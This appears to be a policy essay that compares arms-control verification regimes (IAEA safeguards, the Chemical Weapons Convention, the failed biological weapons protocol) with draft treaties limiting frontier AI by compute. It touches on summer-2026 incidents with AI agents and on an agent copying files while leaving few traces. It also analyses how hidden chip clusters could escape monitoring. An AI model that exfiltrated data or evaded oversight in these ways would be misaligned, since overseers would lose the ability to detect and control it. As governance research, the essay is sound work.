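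The incidents of summer 2026 may have been too mild to have that effect. OpenAI's agents caused alarm in several countries, but the damage did not come close to Chernobyl's, and the United States and China agreed to an incident channel but not a treaty.

The convention's record since 1986 is mixed. Japan informed the IAEA on the day the Fukushima accident began in March 2011. A few weeks later, the plant's operator released slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. The two governments could disagree because the duty to notify depends on whether a release might matter for another country's safety, and the country where the accident happened is the first to judge that.

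A worse case came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. Scientists used the measurements and weather data to trace it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source. The IAEA asked governments in the region for information, and none reported an accident.

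Europeans knew that something had happened because radioactivity drifts across borders, and its origin can often be traced. But the 1986 convention gave no one the right to inspect the Russian plant. An AI agent that copies files from a server may leave few traces, and those may look like the work of an ordinary criminal. A notification duty for AI would therefore depend even more on honest reporting than the nuclear one does.

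## Disclosure and inspection under nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties

Unlike the 1986 notification convention, several arms treaties let foreign inspectors in, sometimes into privately owned factories. The United States, Russia and China have each joined some of these treaties. The record of these treaties is the best available evidence on whether rival states would let outsiders examine AI laboratories and data centres.

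### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would license other, harmless atomic activities. Only the authority would do research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would understand them at least as well as anyone trying to cheat.

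The American officials and scientists behind the scheme doubted that inspection alone would work. A national enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. If the authority alone could run such plants, any other plant would be illegal, and inspectors would only have to find it.

Baruch insisted that no country could veto penalties for violations, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls afterward, and it would not give up its veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council could not adopt it against Soviet opposition. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

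Probably no version of the Baruch Plan would have succeeded. Stalin already had a bomb programme and did not want foreigners running Soviet industry, and Baruch's timetable left the United States with a monopoly on the bomb during the transition. A world authority over frontier AI would raise the same argument about who gives up what first. It would also have to satisfy more parties, because several companies in two rival countries now have frontier models, whereas one government had all the bombs in 1946.

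### Nuclear safeguards and what they missed in Iraq

Governments later settled for inspecting one another's nuclear plants instead of handing them over. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Every other member must place all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards.

A state under safeguards reports how much uranium and plutonium it has, where it keeps the material, and every later change. Inspectors measure samples and compare the results with the operator's records. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. They aim to notice in time if roughly enough material for a first bomb goes missing, which is about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

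In June 2025, safeguards agreements were in force with 191 states, according to the IAEA (2025). The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million of the €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. The EU has complained that nearly a third of members' dues for 2025, €124.2 million, was still unpaid.

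Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material largely in order. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, both at secret sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never used that power to look for a hidden programme. Inspectors uncovered the project only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council ordered it to give them much freer access.

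Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors' reports on Iraq were largely right about the nuclear material it had declared, but they gave other governments almost no information about whether it was building a bomb. Inspectors who tested only the AI models that a company listed could similarly miss dangerous models left off the list.

### The Additional Protocol's research clause

The IAEA needed new legal authority to correct this weakness. In May 1997 its Board of Governors approved the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*, a template for an "Additional Protocol" that each state can add to its safeguards agreement. States that do so must declare buildings, equipment, plans and research as well as nuclear material.

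Governments must give the location and a general description of certain "research and development activities not involving nuclear material". For example, if a state laboratory is developing a laser to enrich uranium, the state must declare the work even if the laboratory has tested the laser only on a non-nuclear metal and has no nuclear material to inspect. The duty covers research on enrichment, reactors, fuel and the reprocessing of spent fuel, but excludes basic science. States must also submit their approved ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle, including planned research, and update their declarations every May.

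Governments have a weaker duty to report private research. If a government does not fund, authorise or control the work, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste. A company designing a new reactor with its own money could fall outside the clause. An AI treaty that copied this wording would miss much of the important work, because private companies do most frontier research.

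The protocol can lead a government to disclose embarrassing research, as it did in South Korea. After the country's protocol took effect in 2004, the government told the IAEA that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced only about a fifth of a gram, but had enriched some of it to 77%, not far below weapons grade.

### How the IAEA checks a research declaration

The Model Additional Protocol forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". IAEA analysts instead look for contradictions, using satellite images, scientific papers and trade data. States must also report exports of specialised equipment and the scale of work at factories that make items such as centrifuge tubes. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2022) explains that the list of such factories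 covers chokepoints in the production of nuclear fuel. If one country reports selling centrifuge parts to another that has declared no enrichment, the buyer would have to explain the discrepancy.

The IAEA normally lets the state explain a contradiction before it asks for access. It then gives at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. At a declared research laboratory, inspectors can look around, measure radiation, wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium, and read relevant production and shipping records, but the protocol does not mention laboratory notebooks.

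The state can ask for managed access, meaning limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection's purpose, as long as the inspectors can still confirm that nothing is hidden. The IAEA must also keep what it learns confidential. A rule in a collection by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) forbids it to pass safeguards information even to other states, with narrow exceptions.

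The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (*IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, 2026) counts 140 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. According to the EU (2026), the IAEA has drawn its "broader conclusion" for 75 of these, meaning it found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, and was still evaluating another 63. The protocol dates from 1997, so this assurance takes a long time to build, even when the state cooperates.

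The five nuclear powers have accepted much less. Britain's version of the protocol, which the UK government publishes, covers research only where it involves or is relevant to a state without nuclear weapons. The American version lets the United States withhold sites and information for national security reasons. Even so, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official analysis, credits the American signature with helping to persuade many other states to accept the protocol early. But inspections under a treaty on frontier AI would have to start with the leading powers, and nuclear safeguards are poor evidence that they would agree.

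### Iran and the risk of declaring a site

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of that month (IAEA, 2026). According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), inspectors have since inspected only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026. In November, Iran refused to discuss resuming other inspections while the United States threatened further attacks. The IAEA cannot say what has happened to Iran's stock of uranium enriched to near weapons grade.

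As the EU points out, Iran's obligations remain in force, but inspectors cannot enter a country that refuses to admit them. Iran also told the IAEA it was worried that information from inspections might leak. Whatever Iran's motives, any government asked to list its largest AI data centres would have a similar worry, because an enemy could use the list to choose targets.

### A private chemical plant under inspection

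The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better precedent in one respect, because it bans the weapons for all 193 members and subjects the great powers to the same inspections as everyone else. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and ordinary chemical factories.

Suppose a British company makes 500 tonnes a year of a flame retardant that contains phosphorus. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of dangerous chemicals do not include this product, but a plant that makes phosphorus compounds could be adapted to make nerve agents. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, a company must declare such a site once a plant there makes more than 30 tonnes a year of one of these compounds. Above 200 tonnes, the site is open to inspection.

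The company reports to a British government office, which declares the site to the OPCW. The declaration gives the owner, the address, the main activities, the number of relevant plants, and a production range, in this case 200 to 1,000 tonnes. The company does not have to include the recipe or its customers' names. Other member states can ask for the list of declared sites.

OPCW software selects sites for inspection partly at random, and the organisation gives Britain at least five days' notice. According to the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), two to four inspectors usually come. British officials check the inspectors' equipment, escort them and help the company protect its secrets. The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. They then have 24 hours, or longer if both sides agree, to tour the plant, compare its records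 with the declaration and check that it does not make nerve agents or other chemicals from the most dangerous list. They may also take samples.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the rules for managed access. A company under inspection can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can also limit sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals, so that inspectors can confirm there is no nerve agent without learning, for example, what a flame retardant is made of. The annex on confidentiality binds members as fully as the main treaty, according to the site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*.

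The chance of a visit is small. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that 66 organisations declared sites of this general type in 2025 and that inspectors visited three, or about one in 22. The three inspections ended with no unresolved issues. Worldwide, the OPCW (2025) approved 210 industrial inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. According to *Agenda Item 13* (2025), by the Indian delegation to the OPCW, the 2027 figure only restores the level before the pandemic.

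The OPCW's budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. Even if industrial inspections used all the verification money, which they do not, each would cost under €160,000. An AI inspectorate could cost many times as much as the OPCW and still cost little compared with a frontier data centre.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
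|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | 191 with safeguards agreements, 140 with both a comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol | 193 | Nearly 190 |
| Inspections | Over 3,000 field verifications in 2024 | 210 at industrial sites in 2026 | None |
| Verification budget for 2026 | €171.4 million | €33.2 million | None |
| Must states declare research? | Yes, under the Protocol | Mainly work with the most dangerous chemicals, and defence programmes | No, though they have agreed to exchange some information |

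The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well for what inspectors can see and count. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Factory inspections, however, could not rule out a secret programme. Russia announced the destruction of its stockpile in 2017, and less than six months later someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Members did not add Novichoks to the list of banned agents until November 2019, and the change took effect the following June, a long delay by the standards of AI development.

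The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its implementing law allows the president to refuse an inspection that threatens national security and prohibits sending samples abroad for analysis. If American negotiators treated AI the same way, they might let foreign inspectors into a data centre but not let them take anything away.

### Challenge inspections

The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The accused state gets 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of the request. As written, this procedure is close to what a government would want if it suspected a rival of training a forbidden model.

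No member has ever requested one. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without asking for an inspection. There are several likely reasons:

- To name the right building, the accuser may have to reveal what its spies know.
- The accused can negotiate over the boundary of the site and delay entry for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. Inspectors who then found nothing would seem to clear it.
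- The accused can demand an inspection in return, perhaps at a military laboratory.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, instead of joining air strikes on suspected weapons sites. An inspection would have had a stronger legal basis than the strikes. However, Syria could have delayed it, and the United States wanted to punish the Syrian government as well as establish the facts.

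The procedure may still deter some cheating, since a government cannot be certain that nobody will use it. But after almost thirty years the threat is much weaker. Under an AI treaty, random inspections of suspicious sites would spare governments some of this embarrassment, because nobody would have to make an accusation first.

### The biological weapons protocol that failed in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors and a support unit of only a few people. The Soviet Union, which helped draft the convention, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

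Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's laboratories. In 1994 Russian inspectors toured sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The visits soon stopped because the governments could not agree on access to military sites. The experience seems to have made the American drug industry more opposed to inspection.

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a verification protocol. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their biological defence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain vaccine factories. A new organisation would have investigated accusations of cheating and made short visits to randomly chosen sites, where the host could decide how much to show.

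On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and offered no hope that it could be fixed. He argued that it would not catch a determined cheater but would endanger defence research and confidential business information. The negotiations collapsed. European allies had supported the draft, but several other governments had their own objections and may have been relieved that the United States took the blame.

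The objection that inspections could expose trade secrets is stronger in biology than in chemistry. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a microbe strain that took years to develop, and an inspector who left with a few cells could grow more. Supporters replied that managed access would solve this problem, as it had in chemical plants, and practice visits in several countries suggested that it could.

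The rejection was probably meant to protect military secrets as well as business secrets. Six weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment, to find out how easily terrorists could do the same. The government called this defensive research, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed. AI companies and the armed forces that buy from them could easily form a similar alliance, with each side's secrecy helping to protect the other's.

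### What corresponds to fissile material in AI

The nearest equivalent of uranium in AI is the advanced chip. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and very few companies can make them. Chips can carry serial numbers and are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, for example, is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms a year, ten times the amount that concerns the IAEA.

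Large data centres are also harder to hide than uranium enrichment plants. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips uses as much electricity as a small city and gives off heat that satellites can detect, while a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

An AI treaty could define an equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium. At 40% of its top speed, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so roughly 8,000 of them could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If a country had 5 million such chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 50,000 could complete six of those runs a year. Inspectors would therefore need very accurate records, and need them from the start, because millions of chips are already in use. This threshold would also have to fall as chips and training methods improved,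 whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little in decades.

The Additional Protocol is a useful precedent for such updates. The IAEA's Board can amend the protocol's lists of declared equipment and activities on expert advice, and the changes take effect four months later without new ratifications.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can often tell what a plant has done because uranium particles cling to surfaces for years, but a chip looks the same whether it has trained a weather model or a cyberweapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that no comparable method can yet detect an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. Research into models' internal workings is not mature enough to settle a dispute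 between governments.

Software is also easy to copy. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Inspectors may notice that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but a thief can copy a model without removing anything. Inspectors therefore have a much better chance of preventing a forbidden model from being trained than of finding every copy afterwards.

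Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than it may seem, because a government can pass a law that obliges companies to admit inspectors. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero collects information from about 350 organisations a year under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The American chemical industry supported the convention, partly because countries outside it would face restrictions on trade in some chemicals. AI companies might see a similar advantage in a treaty if their countries' membership gave them access to chips and foreign markets.

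But a frontier developer has more to lose from a leak than a maker of flame retardant. Its weights are like the drug company's microbes, because anyone who obtains them can use the product without repeating the research. Inspectors should not take the weights away, and should avoid handling them if possible. They could run agreed tests on the company's own computers and leave with only the results, much as the chemical inspectors learn only whether a sample contains a listed substance. The company would have to prove that the inspectors were connected to the right model, which is harder than showing chemical inspectors the right tank.

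The largest difference may be in what governments think they would give up. By the 1990s, most armies with chemical weapons considered them of little use, which made a ban easier to accept. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expected states to accept less of a burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a relatively low priority, though it noted that this might change. Governments now take the dangers more seriously, but they also value frontier AI more, for their economies and their armed forces.

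Rival states have occasionally opened important military programmes to inspection. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory in the Soviet town of Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah, for 13 years. They checked large shipments leaving the gates and did not need to see the production lines. AI models do not leave a data centre as physical shipments, so an AI treaty that kept inspectors out of the laboratory would have to monitor inputs, mostly chips and electricity.

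## Draft treaties that would limit frontier AI through computing power

Governments have not negotiated a treaty that limits frontier AI by controlling chips, but researchers have drafted several. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft would stop the United States, China and every other member from training more powerful general-purpose models, possibly for decades.

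The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the working rules set limits on things they can count. If a developer exceeds those limits without permission, the draft presumes that it is trying to build superintelligence, without requiring proof of intent.

### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
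|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 1.7 trillion word fragments. Between 50 and 100 existing models had passed it by mid-2025, including China's DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴. Companies could keep running these models but could not train similar ones. Further training has a lower limit because many of the existing models have published weights. Nobody can recall those weights, but states may be able to stop people from substantially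 improving the models.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ceiling low because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. They acknowledge that their numbers are guesses. The coalition's technical staff could change them, and could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

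### Registering, concentrating and watching the chips

Any connected group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Running efficiently, they need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group below the limit could complete a prohibited run only very slowly.

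Each member would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. It would also monitor new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that an owner could not write off chips and quietly sell them.

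Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inside the facilities, the coalition could station inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. It could also rerun some of a company's declared computing jobs to see whether the results match. One of the simpler measures is to fit slow network cables. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so a data centre with slow connections can run an existing chatbot but can hardly train a new one. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

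This part of the draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models could not contribute much to AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that once models could do that research, states would also have to control what models do in everyday use, which is more intrusive. According to the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", the leading companies believe they could be close to that point. If the companies are right, a data centre's operator could comply with every training limit and still use models that were already trained to work on prohibited improvements.

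### What an AI company would have to hand over

Member states would need laws to collect the following from companies:

| Information | When |
|---|---|
| Location, type, number and serial numbers of chips, and how they are connected | Within 120 days, then every 90 days |
| Plans to move chips, which need approval | At least 14 days ahead |
| What the chips are computing | As the coalition's technical body requires |
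| All training code, access to all training data, and an estimate of total FLOP | Before any run above 10²² FLOP |
| Changes to the training procedure | When the company makes them |
| Saved copies of the model, including the finished one | On request |

The European Commission can demand a model's source code when it investigates, but under this draft a company would have to show its code before every monitored run and wait for two governments' permission. The requirement would also apply to many universities and small firms, because the draft's threshold of 10²² FLOP is one ten-thousandth of the threshold in California's law.

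Inspectors could read the data only under supervision, with a log kept of what they opened, and could not take storage devices out of the building. But this protection has a serious gap for saved models, because the coalition's technical body must pass everything it receives that is relevant to compliance to the American and Chinese governments, unfiltered. Read literally, that could include a company's finished model, which is what its competitors would most like to have. Negotiators would probably have to replace this clause with tests on the company's own computers.

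The draft would also restrict some research on algorithms and chips, and cancel any contract that forbids employees from reporting violations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

### Who decides

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. At first its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body below it would keep the register, monitor chips and propose new thresholds. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold for up to 30 days. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council could amend the treaty by consensus among its own members.

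The United States and China could tighten the rules without the consent of countries such as Brazil or Germany, so for those countries this would be a supranational regime. The United States and China would each keep control over every decision. This arrangement makes the draft easier for the two decisive countries to accept but harder for all the others.

The veto also weakens inspections of suspected sites, where they matter most. A member could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Sichuan. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection instead goes ahead unless the treaty's council votes to stop it.

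Scher and colleagues expect both powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, which the treaty would forbid other members from obstructing. If one government refused an inspection, the refusal would also give its rival information, and the rival could respond by restarting its own programme. The threat of a restart would help enforce the agreement, but an actual restart would end it.

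### Countries outside the coalition

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to non-members. Other advanced chips would need the coalition's authorisation. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, although the commentary suggests the coalition could stop this too. Joining would therefore be the practical way to keep a national AI industry, a stronger incentive than most treaties offer.

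Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a state party. The draft would follow the model of nuclear safeguards, which Taiwan accepts through a separate arrangement with the IAEA and the United States.

A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Beyond that, MIRI lists trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. States taking such action would have to limit harm to bystanders, justify it publicly and stop once the project stopped.

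The draft bases the use of force on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies to armed attacks, and a training run is not one under any usual reading, even if some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack. A country that never joined the treaty would also keep its rights under the Charter, whatever the members agreed. In practice the clause would threaten weaker states, since nobody is likely to bomb a data centre in the United States or China. After the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, governments may also hesitate to register their data centres, especially as Scher and colleagues list being easier to disable as an advantage of concentrating chips.

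### Auditing the development process instead

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, propose constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, with compliance verifiable by others through reporting and independent audits. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China, so their view is closer to the trust dilemma than to the prisoner's dilemma.

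An auditor of a company's development process might check whether the company ran the agreed tests at the agreed points and stopped when a model failed one. The company would mainly hand over test results, decisions and internal records, and a regulator would not need to know where every chip was. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a treaty of this general kind, with audits of models, information security and company governance. National AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

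Audits have advantages over a fixed compute limit because they can take account of what a model does and resemble duties that companies already have in the EU and will soon have in Illinois. But they allow development to continue, which Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous because nobody knows which test results would show that a much more capable model was safe.

The main weakness of an audit is that it covers only the projects shown to the auditor. Inspectors in Iraq had this problem before 1991. An audit treaty between rivals would therefore still need some control of chips to make it hard to run a second project elsewhere, though its threshold could probably be much higher than 10²⁴.

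### Where enforcement would fail first

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and divides enforcement into three tasks. States must stop anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system, find chips that are already hidden, and prevent the owners of monitored chips from using them for prohibited work.

For each measure, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computing power below which the measure stops working. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs less hardware, so inspectors have to find ever smaller facilities, until the facilities are too small for their methods to detect.

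Known facilities are the easiest to control at any size, because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to control, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. In the worst case, states could therefore halt production. A secret chip factory might become feasible if dangerous models needed much simpler hardware, but it would still be larger than the data centre it supplied.

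Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden facility of that size could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Within a year it could pass even California's threshold, so satellites alone could not enforce a ban at that threshold.

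Inspectors would have to find any group of between 16 and 10,000 chips by other means, such as sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings for only about 15% of the total. Governments could do much better, since they can compel sellers to hand over their records, but missing even 1% of the chips would leave about 200,000 outside the system.

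### How long a compute limit would last

The breaking point also makes it possible to estimate how long a limit would last. Let D be the training compute that a dangerous model needs today, H the amount that hidden hardware can supply, and r the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The limit fails after t years, when D ÷ rᵗ = H, so

t = log(D ÷ H) ÷ log(r).

If a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ FLOP today and that requirement falls threefold a year, hidden hardware that can supply 10²² FLOP would be enough in about 4.2 years, once the requirement has fallen a hundredfold. These figures are assumptions, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

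| Dangerous model needs today | Hidden hardware supplies | Yearly fall in the requirement | Limit fails after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10-fold | 2 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 1.5-fold | 11.4 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 3-fold | 0.6 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 3-fold | 4.8 years |

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 estimate of past progress in algorithms. Progress may be faster now, because the estimate covers years when people did nearly all the research. It can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving in computing power. Another such invention would shorten the first example from 4.2 years to 2.4.

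Assuming a hidden supply of 10²² FLOP is also optimistic, because sixteen H100s, which the draft would leave unmonitored, could supply about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. With that much hidden compute, a limit would protect against a dangerous model for several years only if training one today takes far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues think it does, which is why they call their ceiling a buffer.

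The coalition could respond by lowering the thresholds, but not for long. If progress continued at threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years, and inspectors would then be looking for single machines in private homes. The draft restricts research for this reason. If the restrictions slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the limit in the first example would last more than eleven years.

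### Leaving the agreement, and ending it

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its restrictions would no longer be necessary. Their exit provisions mostly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave. This omission would be a bigger problem for AI, because a ban on superintelligence also means giving up possible benefits, and governments will want to know what conditions would end the ban.

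Under international law, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving. Finke thinks a likely example would be that a country outside the agreement was about to overtake its members.

A state that wants to leave the MIRI draft treaty would have to give 12 months' notice. To protect themselves, the other members could use that time to make sure the departing state did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and that state would have to cooperate. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Governments would be less afraid to join because they could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider who had started building.

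Either notice period works only if the departing state respects it. A country that already had a large data centre could finish a frontier training run in about a month, so having inspectors who could switch off the chips would matter more than the length of the notice.

Finke distinguishes this kind of exit from conditions for relaxing the limit, such as raising it in steps as AI becomes safer. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but companies would spend the last years preparing to race. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until safety research has a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that its methods work. These conditions address the actual danger, but governments could argue indefinitely about whether researchers had met them, and companies would have an interest in declaring success.

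Finke recommends a treaty that combines the two. It would run for a fixed period, and members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. During that period, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development, so governments would not have to agree at the start on scientific questions that nobody can yet answer. But they would have to trust the organisation, and a country that expected to dislike its conditions might leave early.

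### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They argue that people could keep using existing models, that specialised work on drugs or climate models could continue, and that no other field would tolerate a 10% chance of human extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 will reasonably think these losses too great. The exemption for specialised AI may also be hard to apply, because a model that is good at biology research may be good at AI research.

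Another objection is that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, since officials would track researchers and control the largest computers. The paper argues that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. It suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight as safeguards. The argument about companies is fair, but it does little for countries that would have no vote on rules made in Washington and Beijing.

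### Cheating and political will

Many people doubt that rivals would keep to such an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative new technology, though some would require large investments in equipment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie. Its authors include Chinese and Western researchers, so some experts on each side can at least discuss the subject.

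These findings are more encouraging for a limit on very large training runs than for the 16-chip rule. Scher and colleagues themselves expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. They argue for acting early, while large secret facilities probably do not exist and a few owners still hold most chips.

MIRI concedes that the political will for a treaty is lacking. Neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt, and both have since continued to compete. But MIRI argues that political support often looks impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion produces it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards exist. However, respondents were not asked whether they would let Chinese inspectors into American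 data centres.

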